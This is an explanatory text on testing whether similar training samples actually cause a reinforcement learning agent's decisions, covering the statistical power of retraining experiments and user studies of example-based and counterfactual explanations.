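In an invented example, an engineer carries out the test with ten training runs in each group. Removing the five neighbours narrows the gap between braking and coasting by 0.05 on average, and removing the controls narrows it by 0.04. The change has a standard deviation of 0.10 across the runs in each group.

Without the controls, the engineer might report that the precedents account for a tenth of the gap of 0.5. With them, the difference is only 0.01, and its standard error is

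$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{10}+\frac{0.10^2}{10}} \approx 0.045$$

The difference is less than a quarter of its standard error, so the experiment gives no evidence that the neighbours matter more than the controls. It doesn't show that they matter equally either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.10, and the neighbours could have much less influence than the controls or much more. As Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) stress in *How Many Random Seeds?*, a result that isn't statistically significant may mean that there were too few runs.

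The number of runs needed in each group to detect a true difference $\Delta$ is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For $\sigma = 0.10$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the result is about 1,570 runs per group. If each takes a day, both groups together take more than eight years of computing.

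Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, applies the same formula to a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting an improvement of 0.05 then takes 16 runs per group, and detecting one of 0.02 takes 99.

The engineer should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. With a gap of 0.5, a difference of 0.01 would almost never change what the car does. A difference of 0.1 would be worth detecting, which takes only about 16 runs per group.

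Using fewer runs than the formula requires is risky. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an experiment that ran the same algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups differed with a p-value of 0.0016, although only the random seeds distinguished them. The test compared whole learning curves, whose points aren't independent, so the p-value is probably too low. Colas and colleagues compared two algorithms with five seeds each and got a p-value of 0.031, although the algorithms performed equally well. Both examples concern an agent's overall score, and the action gap in a single state may vary even more.

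Counting changed actions takes even more runs, because each run gives only a yes or a no. If five of ten cars coast without the neighbours and one of ten coasts without the controls, the difference looks large, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.14.

One query is also not enough to judge a search method. An engineer who tests 20 queries at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the neighbours never matter. Colas and colleagues describe a simple correction that divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. Each query has its own neighbours, so each needs its own training runs.

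### Cheaper designs

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs needed is to compare runs with the same seed, which cancels some of the chance variation. If the paired changes have a correlation of 0.9, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 157 pairs instead of 1,570 runs per group. The correlation may be much lower when the agents collect their own data, because once two agents take different actions, they train on different experiences.

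Another option is to remove more samples at once, such as the 5,000 nearest instead of the five displayed. This should have a larger effect and leaves fewer substitutes behind. In the corridor example, deleting one copy of the start transition changed nothing, while deleting all twenty changed the action. The control group has to be equally large. A positive result would show that the neighbourhood matters, which is a weaker claim than "I brake because of these five situations". Testing groups of 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 would show roughly how many samples it takes to affect the decision.

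Many queries can also share the same training runs. Liu and colleagues retrained 3,200 times to measure the effects of removing random groups of records for one robot, and repeated this with three seeds. They used the results to test estimates of influence, but the same runs could test similarity. For each query, the engineer would add up the similarity scores of the samples in each removed group and check whether removing groups with higher totals changed the action gap more. This tests whether similarity predicts influence in general, but not whether the top five samples have unusual influence.

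In a small environment such as FrozenLake, the engineer can repeat training thousands of times. A small network on a simple task would be suitable for testing similarity between different states, but a Q-table wouldn't, because updating its values for one state doesn't directly change its values for another. The engineer could also plant a cause, such as a few crashes beside a sign that appears nowhere else, and confirm by retraining that they make the car brake at the sign. If a search then failed to return the crashes for a query at the sign, it would have missed a known cause. Results from a small task may not hold for a large one, though. In most of the classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the measured effects became less reliable as the network grew more complex.

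Exact replay removes the chance variation between runs. Irfan and colleagues could replay training exactly because a Q-table's log contains everything that affects the result. With a deep Q-network, the program would have to save the starting weights and the order of the batches, and do its arithmetic exactly the same way each time. *MAGIC* distinguishes replay, which shows how this particular car would have turned out without the samples, from averaging over seeds, which predicts how a newly trained car would behave without them.

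Nguyen and colleagues give some evidence of how much this could help. When they kept the starting weights fixed and varied only the batches, the average p-value of the measured effects fell from 0.331 to 0.025 for the digits and from 0.692 to 0.487 for the photographs.

Replay still needs controls, because small changes can grow over millions of training steps, and removing any five samples might noticeably change the gap. The engineer could run the replay 100 times, once without the neighbours and 99 times without a different set of matched controls each time. If the neighbours were no different from the controls, removing them would have a 1 in 100 chance of changing the gap the most. The test gives a clear answer if the neighbours' effect stands out from the rest. The result applies only to the recorded log, not to what the car would have learned if it had never had those five experiences.

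## What do people conclude from similar examples?

User studies of example-based explanations have mixed results. Example states helped people see when a simulated car would fail, but real frames from a nearest-neighbour search did not help people pick out a faulty Atari agent. The studies mostly measured how well people could judge or predict a model's behaviour, so they provide little evidence about whether people mistake a similar sample for a cause of the decision.

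### Finding a faulty Space Invaders agent

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, compared two ways of showing when an agent would have acted differently. Their agents played Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship behind three barriers and shoots at approaching aliens. One way was a nearest-neighbour search:

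1. The trained agent played for 25 million steps. For each step, the program stored the frame, the action and the 256 activations of the agent's last hidden layer.
2. Given a query frame, the program found the stored frame with the closest activations in which the agent had taken a different action.
3. The participant saw the query frame, the retrieved frame, and a copy of the query frame with the differences highlighted.

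The other method used a generative network to create a new frame that differed as little as possible from the query but would make the agent act differently.

Participants had to say which of two agents was faulty. The faulty agent couldn't see its own ship because the researchers had masked that part of the screen. Sixty people without expertise in machine learning took part, 30 with each kind of explanation. They played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and gave a first answer. They then went through 20 explanations, ten per agent, and noted for each one which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a chart of their own notes, they answered again.

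| | Right | Wrong | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved frames, before | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| Retrieved frames, after | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| Generated frames, before | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Generated frames, after | 27 | 2 | 1 |

Generated frames raised the share of right answers from 57% to 90%. With retrieved frames, the share fell from 63% to 47%, although this drop isn't statistically significant (p = .14). In the group with generated frames, 60% also named the specific fault, compared with 17% in the group with retrieved frames. Guessing both the agent and the fault would succeed 12.5% of the time.

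According to one passage of the paper, both kinds of explanation made people significantly better at finding the faulty agent. The counts for retrieved frames contradict this. The p-value in that passage, .0009, is about what one gets when testing for any change in the answers, and the largest change was that more people couldn't tell.

All 60 participants said they found the explanations useful, including the 30 whose answers didn't improve. Their opinions alone would have made the retrieved frames look successful.

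### Does it help that the frames are real?

A retrieved frame always shows something that happened in the game, but a generated frame may not. In Seaquest, the generative network once drew two submarines, although the game has only one. In a separate study, 30 people rated how real Space Invaders frames looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97 and generated ones 4.00. The generated frames helped people find the fault even though they looked less realistic.

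Olson and colleagues attribute the retrieved frames' failure largely to their being too different from the original frame. Even among 25 million frames, the nearest one with a different action could have extra aliens on the far side of the screen or come from a new game. A viewer can't tell which of so many differences changed the action. One participant wrote, "I was not sure how it related to the decision to move or shoot." In a retrieved frame for the faulty agent, the ship was in a new place, which hid that the agent couldn't see it. In the generated frames for this agent, the ship never moved, and viewers could notice this over ten examples.

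The same problem would arise with the simulated car. If the nearest case of coasting has a drier road, a lower speed and no lorry, the viewer learns that the car sometimes coasts, but not which difference matters. Poché and colleagues list several desirable properties of such contrasting examples, including realism and changing as few features as possible.

Random moves may have added to the confusion. Olson and colleagues collected game data with an exploration rate of 0.2, so the agent chose some of its actions at random. A search for the closest frame with a different action tends to favour these random moves, because the agent usually prefers the same action in very similar frames. Unless the program excluded them, some of the frames that supposedly showed the agent responding differently showed only a random action.

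The comparison also has limits. The two methods used different rules to choose the alternative action, so drawing frames instead of retrieving them doesn't explain the whole gap between the methods. The agents learned with A3C, an actor-critic method, and the stored frames came from the finished agent's play, not from its training. Most importantly, the search retrieved frames with a different action. The everyday explanation "I brake here because I braked in these five earlier situations" relies on samples with the same action, and the study didn't test whether those confuse people.

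### Prototypes and a car's failures

Better evidence for real examples comes from a user study of prototype-wrapper networks, which choose an action by comparing the present state with a few example states. Kenny and colleagues report that these networks led to better task performance and better-calibrated trust than standard explanations or no explanation. Trust is well calibrated if people rely on an agent where it does well and not where it fails.

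Vamshi and Yang ran a similar study with prototypes that a program had chosen. Two groups of 25 people looked at 20 scenes from a car-racing game and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. One group saw the prototypes. The other read that the car had learned from "millions of simulations" and that no explanation was available. The car drove safely in ten ordinary scenes, and both groups gave these similar ratings. It failed in the other ten, which had new types of road and red obstacles. The group without prototypes tended to overrate the car's safety in these scenes, while the group with prototypes gave more accurate ratings.

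This result suggests that examples can warn people about unfamiliar situations, but the paper gives no statistical test for the difference. The choice of scenes also makes it hard to tell what people understood. The car succeeded in every familiar scene and failed in every unfamiliar one, so someone could have been right all 20 times by rating anything new as dangerous, without knowing anything about how the car decides. Pictures of ordinary road probably make a red obstacle stand out, and the mention of millions of simulations may have reassured the other group. A stricter study would include unfamiliar scenes that the car handles well and familiar ones where it crashes.

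Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action. They slightly preferred prototypes that people had picked, except for acceleration, where the ratings were about equal.

Similar methods can use named concepts instead of examples. Kenny (2024) describes a version that helped drivers predict what a real self-driving car would do. In one case reported by MIT News, the car stopped near a cyclist, but the explanation showed that the model hadn't properly detected the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. The emergency brakes had stopped the car. The explanation corrected the false belief that the model had stopped for the cyclist, though this was a belief about how the car was operating at the time, not about its training. An explanation that showed five earlier stops near cyclists could easily have strengthened that belief.

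### Examples from image classifiers

Most user studies of examples concern image classifiers, and researchers have tested whether examples help people detect a model's errors and predict its answers. Slides by Valeo (2025), a maker of car parts, describe a test with a model that judges from a street image whether a car can turn right. The model's hidden flaw was that obstacles on either side of the road affected its answer. Twenty people saw generated images in which a change to the scene altered the answer, and twenty saw no explanation. The first group correctly predicted the model's answers on new images 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the second. Thirteen people in the first group found the flaw, and nobody in the second did.

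These images were generated, like the more successful frames in Space Invaders. Real examples can help too, but a single one may not be enough. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) compared two kinds of prototype network for images, one that illustrates each prototype with a single picture and one that uses several. Users who saw several pictures were 62.1% accurate, compared with 51.5% for those who saw one, which was not distinguishable from random guessing. Several pictures presumably make it easier to see what the examples have in common. The five neighbours in a typical similar-sample explanation might help in the same way if they come from different episodes, but not if they are nearly identical frames.

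People often don't find the examples informative. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 users rated only 27% of one network's prototypes and 20% of another's as fully useful for identifying the class. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises earlier user studies for using rating scales whose options people can interpret differently.

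A more direct measure is whether people can find and remove bad examples. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes such a task for an image classifier with 1,509 prototypes, 27 of which the researchers had marked as clearly misleading because they showed coloured patches. The researchers told participants to look for colour patches and paid them only if they removed at least a tenth of the misleading prototypes and no more than two others. This tests whether people can spot a known fault among many examples, which is easier than discovering an unknown one, as in the Space Invaders study.

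Trust is the least informative outcome. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large study of several forms of explanation, found that explainability correlated strongly with people's trust in a virtual agent (p < .0001) and also with their performance (p = .01). But the correlation with trust doesn't show whether people trusted the agent in the right cases. In the Amidar study by Druce and colleagues, explanations raised people's ratings of the agent but barely improved their predictions of how it would perform.

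### What people can learn without a causal belief

Similar examples can be useful even if none of them caused the decision. Julie Shah, one of the researchers behind prototype-wrapper networks, told MIT News that people such as fire crews make tactical decisions by matching a new situation to earlier ones and adapting what worked. Someone who has seen a car brake in five varied situations can expect it to brake in a sixth that its network treats as similar. That expectation depends on the network behaving consistently, regardless of where the behaviour came from.

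Examples can also help people notice a mistake quickly. Seeing five examples of shadows while the car coasts towards the fallen motorcyclist would alert a viewer to the mistake, but seeing a Q-value of 8 for coasting would not.

Predicting an agent's actions is often difficult, though, because agents can succeed at games in ways that people find unintuitive. Olson and colleagues decided against a prediction test because an earlier study had found that people given explanations sometimes did worse than random guessing.

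People may also predict an agent's actions better if they know which reward it is pursuing or avoiding. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) trained extra networks alongside an agent to learn how strongly each source of reward affected each state and action. They turned the networks' output into sentences, for example that a path leads past dangerous blue obstacles. In a study with 81 people, 85.7% of those who read the sentences correctly predicted the agent's route both times, compared with 55% of those given no explanation. The figures were 63% for people shown heat-maps and 67% for those shown average Q-values, but the sentences' advantage over these two explanations wasn't statistically significant.

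A list of neighbours can easily leave out what caused the agent's action. In the corridor example, none of the five closest samples showed the reward that made the agent move right. A reader could use those samples to predict that the agent will move right again, but not what it would do if someone removed the reward.

### Mistaking a similar sample for a cause

None of the outcomes above measures whether readers believe the displayed samples caused the decision. Correct predictions can't rule this belief out. Suppose one reader thinks five earlier stops taught the car to brake, and another thinks only that the situations look alike. Both would correctly predict that the car will brake at the next similar junction.

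Their beliefs lead to different actions when they try to change the car. If it brakes too often, the first reader may delete the five stops from the training data and expect the retrained car to brake less. The second would first want to test whether deleting them has that effect. The first reader may also see no reason to keep an old crash that never appears on the display, although the car may have learned to brake from it.

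In the Space Invaders study, people had to work out which objects the trained agent could see. Someone can correctly identify a blind spot and still be wrong about which experiences produced the agent's behaviour. Trust ratings also don't show whether people see the examples as causes, since five safe stops may reassure a reader who does, but also one who takes them as a record of good driving.

Existing results therefore can't show how common the error is.

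### "Resembles" or "learned from"

The caption probably affects what readers conclude. "These situations resemble the present one" describes only a similarity, while "The car learned to brake from these situations" describes them as a cause of the braking.

The wording "The car trained on these situations" lies between the two and may be the most misleading, because it can be literally true. The car also trained on most of the other transitions in the buffer, but singling out five suggests that those five mattered more. The word "because" in the everyday explanation gives a similar impression.

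Published studies have used wording that could encourage such readings. Olson and colleagues titled the third image "AI Response Changed State", which might suggest that it was an edited version of the query even when the program had retrieved a frame from another moment. *Human Understanding of AI Decisions* reprints instructions that told participants an AI was using "prototypes it has learned from previously seen photos". This may well accurately describe a prototype network, but if applied to neighbours from a replay buffer, it would imply a causal link that the search hasn't established.

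The studies described here compared kinds of explanation, not different captions for the same samples, so they don't show how much the wording matters. A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could train a small agent, retrieve five neighbours for a decision, and retrain without them to see whether the decision changes. They would then show these samples to two groups, captioned "resembles" for one and "learned from" for the other, and ask whether the agent would still make the same choice if it had never had these experiences. The test should include some decisions that change and some that don't, so that nobody can do well by always giving the same answer.

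Such a test needs more people than most of these studies had. If 40% of readers make the mistake with one caption and 60% with the other, researchers need about 95 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 30 per group, as in the Space Invaders study, they could reliably detect only differences of about 36 percentage points or more.
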